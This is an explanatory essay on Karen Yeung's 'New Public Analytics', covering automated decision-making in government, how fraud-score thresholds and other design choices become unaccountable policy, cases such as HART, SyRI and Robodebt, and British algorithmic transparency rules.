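# Karen Yeung on the "New Public Analytics" and automated public administration

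## What Yeung means by the New Public Analytics

The New Public Analytics (NPA) is Karen Yeung's name for the spread of automation, algorithmic decision-making and data-driven tools through public administration since about 2010, and for the ideas behind it. Yeung chose the name to echo the New Public Management (NPM), the reform movement that brought markets, contracts and private-sector management into public services from the 1980s. The tools range from websites that take payments to statistical models that score families, migrants or benefit claimants for risk.

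Yeung is a professor in both the law school and the school of computer science at the University of Birmingham. She has served on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI and on a Council of Europe committee on automated data processing and human rights.

Yeung began speaking about the New Public Analytics in 2018. In a 2021 seminar at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, she still called it her "neglected pet project", which she had not written up because nobody had funded it (transcript published as *Data for (Self/Business/Democratic) Governance*, 2021). She had to write it up for the Montesquieu Lecture at Tilburg University, which the pandemic had delayed from early 2020 to October 2022. The *Tilburg Law Review* published the text on 28 February 2023.

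In *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, Yeung (2023) argues that a current reform movement is distinctive and widespread enough to count as an emerging paradigm. She claims that it changes how governments work, how they treat citizens, and how they share power with the private firms that build and run their systems. She also argues that because the techniques look like mere procedure, with no goal of their own, governments can use them to pursue political projects that are anti-democratic in effect, even if nobody intends this. She opens with scandals in the Netherlands, Australia and Arkansas, where automated systems wrongly accused people of fraud, billed them for debts they did not owe, or cut their care. However, her general argument rests mainly on British practice, and she describes her observations as tentative.

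### From New Public Management to the algorithmic turn

The political scientist Christopher Hood coined the term "New Public Management" in the late 1980s. Yeung, drawing on Hood, writes that the reformers of the Thatcher and Reagan years believed markets and competition would make public services cheaper and better. They separated "policy" from "operations" and let the heads of public bodies manage operations within clear limits, in exchange for direct accountability. Where no real competition existed, governments often set up auditors and regulators as a substitute, so reforms intended to reduce bureaucracy also created a good deal of it.

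In 1997 the public lawyer Carol Harlow thought NPM a permanent feature of public administration. By 2001 Hood was writing that the term had "outlived its analytic usefulness". Yeung considers NPM exhausted as an idea by 2010, the year from which she dates NPA. She accepts that parts of NPM, such as performance contracts, survive.

Yeung attributes the rise of the New Public Analytics to several causes. Cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning made it possible. Among the social causes, she ranks the commercial success of online firms highest. Public managers saw what these firms could do with predictions from users' clicks and wanted to do the same. Austerity made labour-saving tools attractive. Public bodies already held large stores of administrative data, at a time when people were calling data "the new oil". Consultants were also selling "data-driven solutions" to managers who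 wanted a clear view from the centre. By 2017, Britain's Government Digital Service, the Cabinet Office unit set up in 2011 to drive digital reform, had reportedly built more than 800 data dashboards for departments.

Other writers give a similar account of the motives. Dencik, Redden, Hintz and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘golden view’*, link the British turn to analytics to the austerity that followed the 2008 financial crisis. O’Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, finds that austerity and accuracy are still the usual justifications. Nobody in this literature has compared the importance of these causes, and Yeung calls the wish to look innovative only a "likely" motive.

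### Written rules and learned models

NPA covers two different kinds of software. Rule-based systems follow instructions that people wrote in advance, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed the limit. Some are little more than digital vending machines, while others, including some fraud detectors, follow long, complicated decision trees. Machine learning systems use a model derived from patterns in past data. Governments use them to score and rank people or things by risk, manage traffic and staffing, recognise faces and objects, and process speech and text, as in chatbots.

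Suppose a welfare agency has a million claims and two hundred investigators. Its data scientists take past claims, mark the ones where investigators found fraud, and run an algorithm to find the features associated with it. The resulting model gives every new claim a risk score. The data scientists start with whatever data the agency happens to have, whereas researchers in a conventional statistical study would start with a hypothesis, collect data to test it and interpret the result.

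Claimants who moved house twice in a year might score high, but the reason can't be read from the model. They may cheat more, or make more mistakes on the forms, or earlier investigators may have singled them out more often and so found more. Yeung thinks such a model is best understood as a technology that serves an organisation's purposes, and that it does not contribute to robust and replicable knowledge. She quotes the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who write that the goal of machine learning was "operational effectiveness" and that biased predictions were acceptable as long as they were better.

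The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Conventional statistics also deals in correlations, as Yeung says, and she concedes in footnotes that scientists use machine learning for replicable research and that some probabilistic methods help to isolate causes. But the test of success does differ. The agency will be content if its investigators find more fraud per hour, even though this gives it no explanation to offer the people they investigate.

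### The seven traits

Yeung identifies seven traits that NPA systems share "to a greater or lesser extent". The table applies each to the fraud score.

| Trait | What it means | In the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance through algorithms | Computation becomes the basis for ordering and coordinating | A number determines which claims investigators open |
| Foundations in data science and statistics | Patterns in past data yield predictions an organisation can use | The model comes from earlier investigations |
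| Reliance on datafication | People and events become quantified digital records | A claimant consists of dates, sums, addresses and codes |
| Automation of tasks | Machines do some or all of what staff did | Software sorts the claims, and may suspend payments |
| Iterative development | Teams release, test and revise in short cycles ("agile" development) | The agency keeps adjusting the features and the cut-off |
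| A socio-technical system set to "optimise" | Software, staff and rules together serve the goals of whoever directs them | More money recovered per hour; some honest claimants face pointless checks |
| Imitation of commerce | Reformers promise a better process and no grand political aim | Ministers announce "better targeting" and no change in welfare policy |

Much of Yeung's later argument depends on the idea of optimisation. She gives the example of a navigation app that finds each driver the fastest route but fills quiet suburban streets with traffic, which is optimal for the user and worse for the residents. A firm aims for profit, which it can measure, but a welfare agency has to pay people what they are owed, prevent fraud, treat claimants fairly and keep costs down. No formula determines how much of one aim the agency should give up for another, so someone has to decide, though the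 word "optimise" makes that decision sound like a calculation.

Other traits fit real systems less well. The commercial model of datafication depends on a continuous stream of behavioural data, but Yeung admits that governments mostly hold administrative records that are episodic, incomplete and often wrong. A purely rule-based system has no learned model, so the second trait barely applies to it. The Australian debt system she opens with worked by automated data matching. She sets no minimum number of traits, and a benefits calculator from the 1990s would arguably show three of them.

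### Five promises and an ideology

The seventh trait is political. Yeung thinks the technologies come with five "tacit political promises", even though reformers may disclaim any grand purpose, and she suspects that almost every system comes with at least three of them.

The promise of automation is relief from toil, but critics Yeung cites doubt it. The writer Astra Taylor prefers the term "fauxautomation" because people still do the work, out of sight, and the sociologist Judy Wajcman finds that the machines bring worse jobs instead of less work. The promise of datafication is that a state with enough data can understand its population and predict its behaviour, a belief that several scholars call "dataism". Smartness is a system's capacity to sense and respond to changes in its surroundings, and its proponents hope it will provide resilience against unforeseen threats.

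Continuous experimentation comes from software development, where a product is never finished and each version corrects the last. The legal scholar Fleur Johns calls its use in the public sector "governance by prototype". The seamless user experience comes from consumer gadgets. As evidence, Yeung cites the consultancy McKinsey's advice that digital public services should be "delightful" and so increase trust in the government's "digital brand".

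Yeung's list has changed. In the ADM+S seminar, the five items were automation, dataism, smartness, the seamless experience and responsibilisation, which means shifting responsibility for a risk or an error from the state onto the individual. By 2023, continuous experimentation had replaced responsibilisation, which Yeung now treated as one of NPA's consequences. The change makes sense because no minister would promise responsibilisation to voters. It also shows how much the list depends on interpretation. Consultants' brochures are weaker evidence of what officials believe than of what consultants say. Yeung leaves open whether any of the promises come true.

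Yeung sees "neoliberalism with a techno-solutionist makeover" behind the New Public Analytics (NPA), though she considers it too early to tie NPA to one definitive ideology. Following the political theorist Jodi Dean, she defines neoliberalism as the remaking of social and political life on the ideal of competition within markets. Techno-solutionism is the critic Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that digital technology and markets together can solve public problems. Yeung calls it neoliberalism's "handmaiden" because it treats social problems as business opportunities and leaves the market itself alone.

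The caution is wise. NPM clearly meets Dean's definition because it made public bodies compete, whereas a fraud score doesn't make anyone compete. Fraud scoring is connected to markets through the firms that sell such systems and the budget cuts that make them attractive, and a government with quite different politics could use the same software. Yeung's third claim, that the techniques are empty enough to serve many values, supports this point. The diagnosis fits the British governments she observed better than it fits NPA itself.

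### How new is it?

Yeung uses "paradigm shift" in a dictionary sense, to mean a time when the usual way of doing or thinking about something changes completely, and says that public administration appears to be on the cusp of one. She expressly does not mean a scientific revolution of the kind the historian Thomas Kuhn described, or claim that NPA is the only or the most important reform movement. In 2021 she had offered "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model for comparing real cases, as an alternative. The choice of term affects how her account should be tested, because an ideal type need only be useful, whereas the claim that a paradigm shift is happening can be true or false.

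Her evidence that it is happening comes from surveys of projects. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, for instance, described a "substantial acceleration" in the use of automated systems between its 2019 and 2020 reports. These surveys show that governments were trying many projects, but give little idea of what share of ordinary administration had changed.

In *Administration by Algorithm?*, a chapter in a book that Yeung co-edited, Veale and Brass (2019) had already asked whether machine learning in government continues e-government or poses a fundamentally different challenge. They point out that governments had long used data as general evidence for policy, but were now building models to help with day-to-day operational decisions. For example, a minister might read a report that fraud is rising in one region, while an investigator might use a fraud score to decide which address to visit.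 This change is probably the best candidate for something new in NPA, but it is narrower than everything Yeung puts under the name.

Shirley Kempeneer (2023) makes a different criticism in *What is New About the New Public Analytics?* She shares Yeung's alarm but argues that NPM causes many of the problems people attribute to data analytics, through disaggregation (breaking government into separate units), competition, incentives and evidence-based policy making. She proposes placing less blame on new analytics and more on the "old political systems" that use them in anti-democratic ways.

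The fraud score shows why this is hard to dismiss. If the treasury judges the agency by how much money it recovers, the agency will press claimants hard whether or not it uses a model. If the law requires claimants to repay a whole year's benefit because of one late form, the cruelty comes from the law rather than the model.

Yeung can partly answer Kempeneer. She chose the name to signal continuity as well as a break, she notes that Hood already associated information technology with NPM, and her ideological diagnosis already concedes much of Kempeneer's point. On her account, the break lies in how the choices reach people. NPM gave managers discretion and held them accountable for it. In an automated system, the decisive judgement may be a setting that a developer chose, which software then applies to everyone at once without an official deciding any particular case. Targets can explain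 why an agency is harsh, but not why nobody in it can say how a particular claimant came under suspicion.

Yeung's cases are not enough to determine how much of the harm comes from New Public Management (NPM) and how much from analytics. To find out, researchers could compare agencies with similar targets, some with automated scoring and some without, or study governments that adopted analytics without first going through NPM. Yeung did not investigate Latin America, Asia or Africa, where such cases might exist.

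Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and colleagues use a rival name, "digital-era governance". They announced in 2006 that NPM was dead and that digital-era governance had replaced it. *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance* (Dunleavy and Margetts, 2023) updates the theory, which tracks digital technology itself, the division of work between the centre and local bodies, and the joining-up of services across departments. The first wave, in the 2000s, was defined largely by its contrast with NPM. In the second, after the 2008 crisis, governments under pressure to save money moved services online and took some digital work back from contractors. Data science and AI drive the third wave.

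Their account of what changed is more specific than Yeung's. Bureaucracies used to reduce a person's circumstances to a few fixed fields and discard the rest. NPM added targets and performance indicators, which were also fixed in advance. Agencies can now keep the whole record, such as police body-camera video or the full text of an interview, and analyse it again later for purposes nobody originally had in mind.

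Even so, Dunleavy and Margetts have never claimed more than a "quasi-paradigm". They also cite the National Audit Office's 2023 finding that outdated IT systems and ageing data were still a key source of inefficiency across British government. That finding is hard to reconcile with a complete change in the accepted way of doing things, at least in Britain, the country Yeung knows best.

Yeung mentions digital-era governance only in a list of earlier labels. She argues that this literature in general dealt mainly with internet communication between the state and its citizens, whereas NPA is about automating tasks. That is a fair reply to studies of government websites, but it is less convincing against the third wave of digital-era governance, which came out after her lecture and covers prediction, classification and risk models for individual cases. Her question still differs from that of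 Dunleavy and Margetts, because they ask chiefly how the state should reorganise to use its new capacities and she asks who bears the burdens when it does.

### Uptake, and the arrival of generative AI

Most early users of Yeung's term were replying to her. *New Public Law in Response to New Public Analytics* (2023) starts from the premise that a "paradigmatic shift" has occurred and examines how administrative law should respond. Taylor (2023), in *In Search of Public Values in Private Systems*, applies the term to private firms and finds no settled standard for how far they may intervene in people's lives. Keymolen (2023), in *New Public Analytics*, focuses on the human side rather than the technology. *Challenging New Public Analytics with a Public Understanding of Technology* (2023) discusses the public's capacity to take part in decisions about itself.

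There is little sign of the term outside that circle. Saxena and Guha (2023) give it one sentence in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, an ethnography of an American child welfare agency. They treat NPA as a further shift within digital-era governance that embeds neoliberal principles and draws attention away from structural problems. This places Yeung's concept within the rival one, which is a reasonable way to relate the two but perhaps not what she intended.

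Yeung planned the Tilburg lecture as the first part of a trilogy. She gave the second part, on what a "New Public Law 2.0" might look like, to a Swedish research network in November 2020, but neither it nor the third seems to have appeared in print. She and Adam Harkens did develop one part of the argument, on the design choices inside criminal-justice tools, in two articles for the journal *Public Law*.

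Yeung based her traits on systems that sort and score, but governments are now adopting generative AI, which produces text, and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The OECD's *AI in justice administration and access to justice* cites a Consultation Analyser, dated 2024, from i.AI, the British government's AI unit. Yeung's scheme already covers this application, since in 2021 she listed software that digests the public's answers to consultations as an example of NPA. The traits of algorithms, automation and the appeal to a better process also apply to the newer systems.

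Datafication still applies to language models, but in an altered form. Respondents no longer have to choose from fixed categories, because a model can reduce whatever they wrote to themes afterwards. Dunleavy and Margetts's idea of keeping the full record and analysing it later describes this better than Yeung's quantified data points do. Optimisation fits less well, because there is no obvious way to measure how good a summary of ten thousand letters is, whereas a fraud score has a target that the agency picked. If the agency builds on a general-purpose model, it also inherits choices that the supplier made for other customers, so Yeung's "system director" becomes two parties, the agency and the supplier, with different aims.

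The evidence on AI agents so far is mostly sales material. Deloitte's *Government Trends 2026* (2026) has a chapter on how agentic AI "accelerates personalized public services"; Yeung cited the 2022 edition of the same series as an example of consultants pursuing government contracts. An agent given the fraud caseload could query records, write to claimants, process their replies and refer some claimants for prosecution, following different steps in each case. There might then be no single score to inspect or dispute, a situation Yeung's automation trait covers only loosely.

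## How technical design choices become unaccountable policy

When software produces a score, someone has to decide what it is for and how high it must be to trigger action. Yeung calls these decisions techno-operational choices, because they look like engineering but settle questions of value or policy. Her argument that they escape scrutiny starts from the difference between a public body and a firm.

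A social media company sets its feed to keep people on the site so that they see more advertisements. This may be bad for users, but in a competitive market they can leave, which limits how badly the company can treat them. Citizens dealing with a public body, such as a tax office, cannot go elsewhere. A public body also has no single aim like profit, so someone has to choose what it optimises for. Yeung infers that, unless something stops it, the body will optimise for its own benefit, typically by cutting costs or increasing efficiency.

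Yeung accepts that officials made choices of this kind long before they had computers, but she thinks that who makes them and who can see them have changed. Public bodies typically leave a system's configuration to technical developers, who may not realise that they are trading one value against another, so nobody states the trade-off or gives reasons for it. Even a deliberate choice is hard for outsiders to see because it is part of complicated software. A system can therefore depart from an agency's legal mandate without anyone deciding that it should.

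### Who sets the threshold?

In an example that is not Yeung's, a welfare agency pays 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. A model scores each claimant, and the agency investigates those who score above a threshold. The developers can offer two settings.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent claimants flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 5% | 1% |
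| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 200 | 500 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Chance that a flagged person is fraudulent | 14% | 34% |
| Share of all claimants classified correctly | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The lower threshold catches 300 more fraudulent claimants and puts 3,960 more honest people under investigation, or about 13 for each extra fraud. An agency that prefers it is treating a missed fraud as at least 13 times as bad as a false accusation. Data about past claims cannot show whether that is right, because it depends partly on what happens to people after they are flagged. If a flag leads to a short phone call, many people would accept the lower threshold. If the agency stops payments until claimants clear their names, the lower threshold means that 4,950 honest people lose their income instead of 990.

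Overall accuracy, the usual measure of a good model, doesn't determine which threshold to use either. The higher threshold classifies more people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be even more accurate, at 99%, and would catch no fraud. A better model might reduce both kinds of error, and finding one is a technical job. But as long as the model makes mistakes, someone has to decide which kind to prefer.

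Real systems can have worse odds of flagging the right people. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, describe a Dutch project, Waterproof, that looked for people who falsely claimed to live alone to receive a higher benefit. Officials matched the water bills of 63,000 people against welfare records and flagged 457 whose water use was suspiciously low. They found fraud in 42 of these cases, about one in eleven. A fifth of those flagged had an innocent explanation, such as a broken meter or a system for recycling household water. These figures don't show how much fraud the check missed.

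Software does have an advantage over two hundred investigators who each have their own idea of what looks suspicious, but only if the agency publishes the number the software uses. People can then find and argue about that number more easily than the investigators' hunches.

### When the software works

Yeung also argues that developers tend to define a problem by what the software can do. Her example is Covid contact-tracing apps. Even an app that identified every infected user and alerted everyone they had met would not reduce infection unless those people then stayed at home, which depends on things outside the app. She thinks policymakers who championed the apps overlooked this. Her argument shows that technical success is not enough, but it does not show that the apps failed to reduce infection.

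Agile development also undoes NPM's separation of policy from operations, because the policy in force is whatever the current version of the software does. The rule of law requires enough stability and finality for people to know how the rules apply to them. In the fraud example, the agency could lower its threshold in a routine update and put nearly 4,000 more honest people under investigation without changing any rule they could read.

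The British government used agile methods to build Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age. Yeung cites a 2020 report which found that even the code for the core benefit calculation remained closed, which made it harder for campaigners and political parties to model changes to the system.

The older "waterfall" method, in which developers finish each stage before starting the next, was hardly better for citizens, since projects often ran over budget and still failed to meet people's needs. Agile teams also tend to keep exact logs of their changes to the code. The logs don't include what a change means for claimants or who approved it, but an agency could publish that information with each release. Yeung says only that developers "may be averse" to documenting every revision, so the problem may be more with how governments use agile than with agile itself.

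Yeung's most disturbing case is QMM, a database that helped German accommodation centres provide refugees and asylum seekers with shelter, food, clothes and medical care. Residents used swipe cards to get back in after an absence, and the system logged who came in and when. Logging this was a small design decision, and it was harmless until immigration authorities secretly used the data to locate migrants and seize them for deportation. They kept no official record of doing so. European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, but a breach that nobody records is hard to challenge. Yeung compares QMM with a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in 1941, under Nazi occupation, to show where Jews lived. The occupiers used it to round up 65,000 people. Drawing on the political scientist James C. Scott, she argues that such records amplify what a state can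 do, for good or ill.

The designers of a dashboard choose what officials see. Since 2012, for example, a "Number 10 Dashboard" has shown the prime minister indicators of public services, the economy and social media trends on a single screen. Designers tend to favour data the government collects consistently, even if other information matters more, and they often omit margins of error and known weaknesses in the data. In the fraud example, an investigator might see a red label reading "high risk". At the lower threshold, it would be equally true to write "six out of seven people with this label are honest", and an investigator who read that would probably conduct the interview differently.

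### Which laws might a developer break?

Yeung and Harkens examine the legal consequences of technical design choices in criminal justice. They argue that developers learn to reduce a problem to inputs and outputs and to treat everything else as noise, a mindset the paper calls "contextual detachment". Developers treat where the data came from and what happens to people afterwards as outside the task, and in policing the context they discard includes the law. They rarely document these simplifications formally, and nobody can reconstruct them by inspecting the finished system.

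In the second part of the article, Yeung and Harkens follow a tool through four steps of development, drawing on three systems. London's Metropolitan Police used the Gangs Matrix to list people it linked to gangs and grade them red, amber or green. Durham Constabulary used HART to predict whether people it had arrested would offend within two years. Dutch authorities used SyRI to look for tax and welfare fraud until a court in The Hague ruled it unlawful.

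| Step | Design choice | Legal duties at stake | Example from Yeung and Harkens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which records stand for the thing to predict | Privacy and data protection; considering only what the law makes relevant | HART used arrests to predict offending |
| Building the model | Which errors to make less likely | Liberty; fair trial, including the presumption of innocence | HART's designers preferred false alarms to missed dangers |
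| Testing it | Which measure of quality to use | Any of these duties, since an accurate tool can still be unlawful | Past data can't show what people kept in custody would have done if released |
| Designing the interface | What the officer sees with the score | Giving reasons; allowing challenges; deciding without bias | They could not establish whether officers received explanations with the scores |

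The first row depends on a basic rule of English administrative law, that officials must take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. If a statute requires officials to decide whether a suspect is likely to commit a crime on bail, a prediction that the suspect will be arrested again is not a prediction of the right thing. Some people who are arrested are never charged or are acquitted, and many crimes lead to no arrest. According to Yeung and Harkens, an official who detained someone solely because of such a prediction would be acting unlawfully. They think tools of this kind should at least be labelled "arrest predictor".

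Regulators and courts have applied some of these duties. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Gangs Matrix relied on excessive personal data and failed to distinguish victims from suspected gang members. The Commissioner also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, because the Matrix disproportionately singled out black men. In the SyRI case, the court accepted that the state could use data to detect fraud but held that linking so many sources was a disproportionate intrusion into private life.

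HART comes closest to the threshold example, because its designers deliberately made false alarms more likely. They thought "it is worse to misclassify a dangerous offender as harmless" than to make the opposite mistake. Yeung and Harkens object that the people HART assessed had only been arrested, and that the law presumes them innocent. They want the model to reflect the same priority as the criminal courts, which accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse.

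The setting was even odder given the tool's purpose. Durham used HART to select people for Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution and a criminal record by keeping to a four-month contract. Only people with a "moderate" score were eligible, so confusing a high-risk person with a low-risk one made no difference to the result. Errors mattered only if they moved people into or out of the moderate group, and anyone whom the designers' caution pushed from moderate to high lost the chance to take part.

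The argument from the presumption of innocence is more open to dispute. That presumption concerns whether someone has committed a crime, whereas HART predicted what they would do later. To connect the two, Yeung and Harkens use a "presumption of harmlessness", which they take from legal scholarship rather than from a ruling about error thresholds. Their argument is strong against locking people up on a prediction, but weaker when the decision is about entry to a rehabilitation programme.

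HART also fits Yeung's general account only in part. Everyone involved knew that the threshold was more than an engineering decision. The force's head of criminal justice at the time described the preference in a master's thesis, and called it a "value-judgement built into an algorithm" in a paper she co-wrote. But the public has these details because one official chose to write about them. The Metropolitan Police would say only that the Gangs Matrix used a "complex scoring system". HART was the only one of the three tools for which Yeung and Harkens found public information about error thresholds. This is good evidence of secrecy, but it doesn't show how often developers make such choices without noticing.

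They conclude that developers should work with public lawyers from the start, and that authorities should not use a tool unless they can show that it complies with the law.

### Can existing law cope?

In *New Public Law in Response to New Public Analytics*, Johan Wolswinkel argues that administrative law has already dealt with some of these challenges in response to New Public Management. He thinks its general principles can be extended to automation and datafication to some extent but may reach a limit, which would strengthen the case for rethinking the law's basic assumptions.

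Wolswinkel's later proposal for the Dutch constitution, in *Good administration in a digital environment* (2024), is a generally worded right to have government bodies handle one's affairs impartially, fairly, transparently and within a reasonable time, whatever technology they use. Dutch judges have relied mainly on transparency in cases about algorithms, although the equivalent article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't mention it explicitly. He also proposes a duty on the authorities to protect and improve the digital environment. He suggests that this right and duty together could even imply a right to algorithmic decisions, if these were the way to decide fairly and on time. Yeung concentrates on the harm automation does, but claimants also have grounds for complaint when they wait a year for a decision from an overworked official.

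Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, are more confident that automated systems can satisfy the rule of law. They want legislation to specify in some detail what a system may do, and they want agencies to give detailed reasons for their decisions, especially about the information and data they used. These reasons would make human review, legal remedies and regular monitoring possible.

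Galetta and Hofmann share much of Yeung's diagnosis. Norway is trying to reserve full automation for decisions that involve no discretion, but they doubt that anyone can draw such a line, because programmers build interpretations of the law and elements of discretion into the software. They are also wary of treating human approval as a safeguard. An official who would have to search every database by hand to check a recommendation will rarely do so, and the official's discretion may therefore be an illusion even when a person formally approves the decision.

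It is difficult to decide how much detail to put in the law. If legislation fixed the fraud threshold, parliament or a minister would have to amend it whenever the model changed. If it merely authorised "risk assessment", the developers would still choose between 990 and 4,950. Legislators could instead limit outcomes, such as the share of honest claimants an agency may flag, and let developers adjust the software within that limit. That would make the policy decision visible, though the agency would have to keep checking a random sample of unflagged claims to know whether it was complying. Galetta and Hofmann's demand for reasons wouldn't be enough to expose that decision, because an agency could give the reason "Your score was above the threshold", which a claimant can verify without learning why the threshold was set there.

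Keymolen agrees that law and oversight are necessary but thinks them insufficient, because professionals still have to make choices within the rules. A civil servant can carry out each legal check mechanically or with its purpose in mind. She asks professionals to be modest, by recognizing what the data leave out and listening to criticism, and bold enough to step in early and treat design as politics. One of her examples is an app for reporting damaged roads. Fewer reports came from areas with fewer smartphone users, and those areas ended up with a maintenance backlog. An official with both qualities might have asked who was missing from the data and sent out inspectors despite the lack of reports.

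Boldness suggests who should choose the threshold, though none of these virtues determines what it should be. Keymolen says decisions about how technology operates belong to parliament, ministries, regulators and policymakers, not just to the companies that build it. She also concedes that professionals can't exercise much virtue over a system they don't understand, and that speaking out is easier when the law protects whistleblowers. Her answer therefore depends on some of the same legal reforms as the others.

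### What Britain now publishes

All these proposals require someone outside the development team to know what the team chose. Britain's main attempt to make this possible is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools. The standard was voluntary when it began in 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become compulsory for central departments, and a year later the government added compliance to its controls on digital spending, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported. There are exemptions, including for national security.

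Publication lagged behind the announcement. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for the rollout, says in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. The government then promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies. According to OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the government met this target, with a total of 125 records and more in progress. An undated private count, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

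The compulsory rollout was still under way in February 2026, when the minister Ian Murray answered a parliamentary question about it (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). He said the standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". The promise for 2025 covered tools that departments had "identified", so fulfilling it does not show whether they overlooked any.

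The records explain how tools work, what they are for and how they affect decisions about citizens. Yeung and Harkens want a register to contain much more. Their list of ten items includes the legal authority for a tool, the data behind it, the tests it passed, any evidence that its predictions have a causal basis, and the safeguards against error. It also includes the error thresholds and other trade-offs, how the developers arrived at them, and who decided.

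In the fraud example, the agency could truthfully publish that its model scores claims using past investigations, that it helps direct investigators, and that a person always makes the final decision. Readers would learn that the tool exists, which is useful, since a House of Lords committee complained in 2022 that it could not be certain what technologies the justice system was using. But they would not learn that the agency chose a threshold that flagged 4,950 honest people when it could have flagged 990. To show that, the record would have to include the error rates at the chosen threshold, the alternatives the agency rejected and the office that approved the choice. The agency would also have to add a new entry whenever it changed the threshold.

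Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of its algorithms and trust in them. These two goals may conflict, since a claimant who read about the 4,950 would understand the system better but might well trust it less.

The duty to publish also does not cover the British tools that Yeung and Harkens studied. Outside central government and the arm's-length bodies in the rollout, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages organisations to complete records. Police forces are among those organisations, so a force that built a successor to HART today could leave its thresholds unpublished.

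## How automated decisions shift the burden of error onto citizens

When a record is blank or wrong, software can pay the claim, refuse it or pass it to a member of staff, and somebody has to decide which. Yeung argues that public bodies choose digital defaults that protect themselves. The person affected then has to discover the mistake, prove it and persuade an official to correct it, even if the agency made it.

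Her simplest example involves a private insurer. The American writer Virginia Eubanks and her partner received cards from the insurer confirming their health cover. A month later, Eubanks learned that they had no cover, and the insurer refused to pay for medicines and surgery. She eventually traced the refusal to a missing start date in her digital record, which an employee had probably forgotten to enter. The insurer could have set its system to flag missing dates for staff to check. Instead, the system treated a missing date as no cover, and the customer had to find out why.

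Yeung sees such defaults as a form of responsibilisation. She also applies the word to tools that governments offer people in place of a public service. After a London police officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021 as she walked home, the Home Office backed an app that follows a user's route and alerts chosen friends if she strays from it or stops for too long without responding. Campaigners objected that the app made women responsible for their own safety and did nothing about violent men. It is a milder case than a default that stops someone's benefits, because people can ignore the app.

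Yeung doesn't think that data analysis always has this effect. *The ‘golden view’*, by Lina Dencik and colleagues, claims that responsibilisation is "embedded in data-driven forms of governance", but Yeung is "not entirely convinced". A dashboard may show where the risks are highest, but that doesn't determine what a government should do about them. Yeung calls the belief that it does the "seeing is solving" fallacy. For example, a welfare agency could respond to a high fraud score by opening a criminal inquiry, or by phoning the claimant to help correct the form.

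She is right about the response, but Dencik has a point about the diagnosis. A fraud model built from claimants' records can show that people who move house often are risky, but not that the form is confusing or the benefit too low to live on, because neither is in the data. The agency has therefore looked for the problem in individuals before anyone decides what to do about them.

The difference between scoring people and acting on the score also matters legally. In the title of a chapter she announced in 2023, Yeung accuses public authorities of relying on machine learning "to avoid their duty to justify preventive interventions". A preventive intervention is action against people because of what they might do or might have done, such as stopping a payment before anyone has established fraud. Even at the stricter threshold in the fraud example, about two in three people flagged were honest.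 Those odds may justify a phone call, but to stop a claimant's income, the agency should have to say what it knows about that claimant and why it can't wait.

### Robodebt

People who apply for a benefit ordinarily have to show that they qualify, and an agency that paid every doubtful claim would have to recover much of the money later. But when a government demands money back from someone, it ordinarily has to show that the person owes it. Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed this burden, requiring hundreds of thousands of people to show that they did not owe the money.

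Australia's Department of Human Services developed the system and started it in 2015, at first as a pilot, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. Yeung writes that the Australian Tax Office began using it in 2016, but the Tax Office's role was to supply income data. This matters because the department paid the benefits and already knew what each person had reported earning each fortnight. It compared those reports with a cruder estimate and presumed that the estimate was right.

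The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the procedure. The software took a person's annual pay from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they failed, it demanded repayment.

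Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings during that time. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
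| Correct reduction in benefit per fortnight | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | A$200 |
| False debt | None | A$2,600 |

The tax record and the worker's reports are both correct. The whole debt comes from dividing A$13,000 by 26. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefit don't typically have steady work all year. The social security researcher Peter Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that researchers had long known that many recipients' earnings varied during the year.

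To clear the debt, the worker would have to show what she earned each fortnight. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips more than five years old, perhaps from a firm that had closed. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Yeung's figure of almost half a million counts people who received notices, some of whom may not have paid. She also mentions at least three reported suicides.

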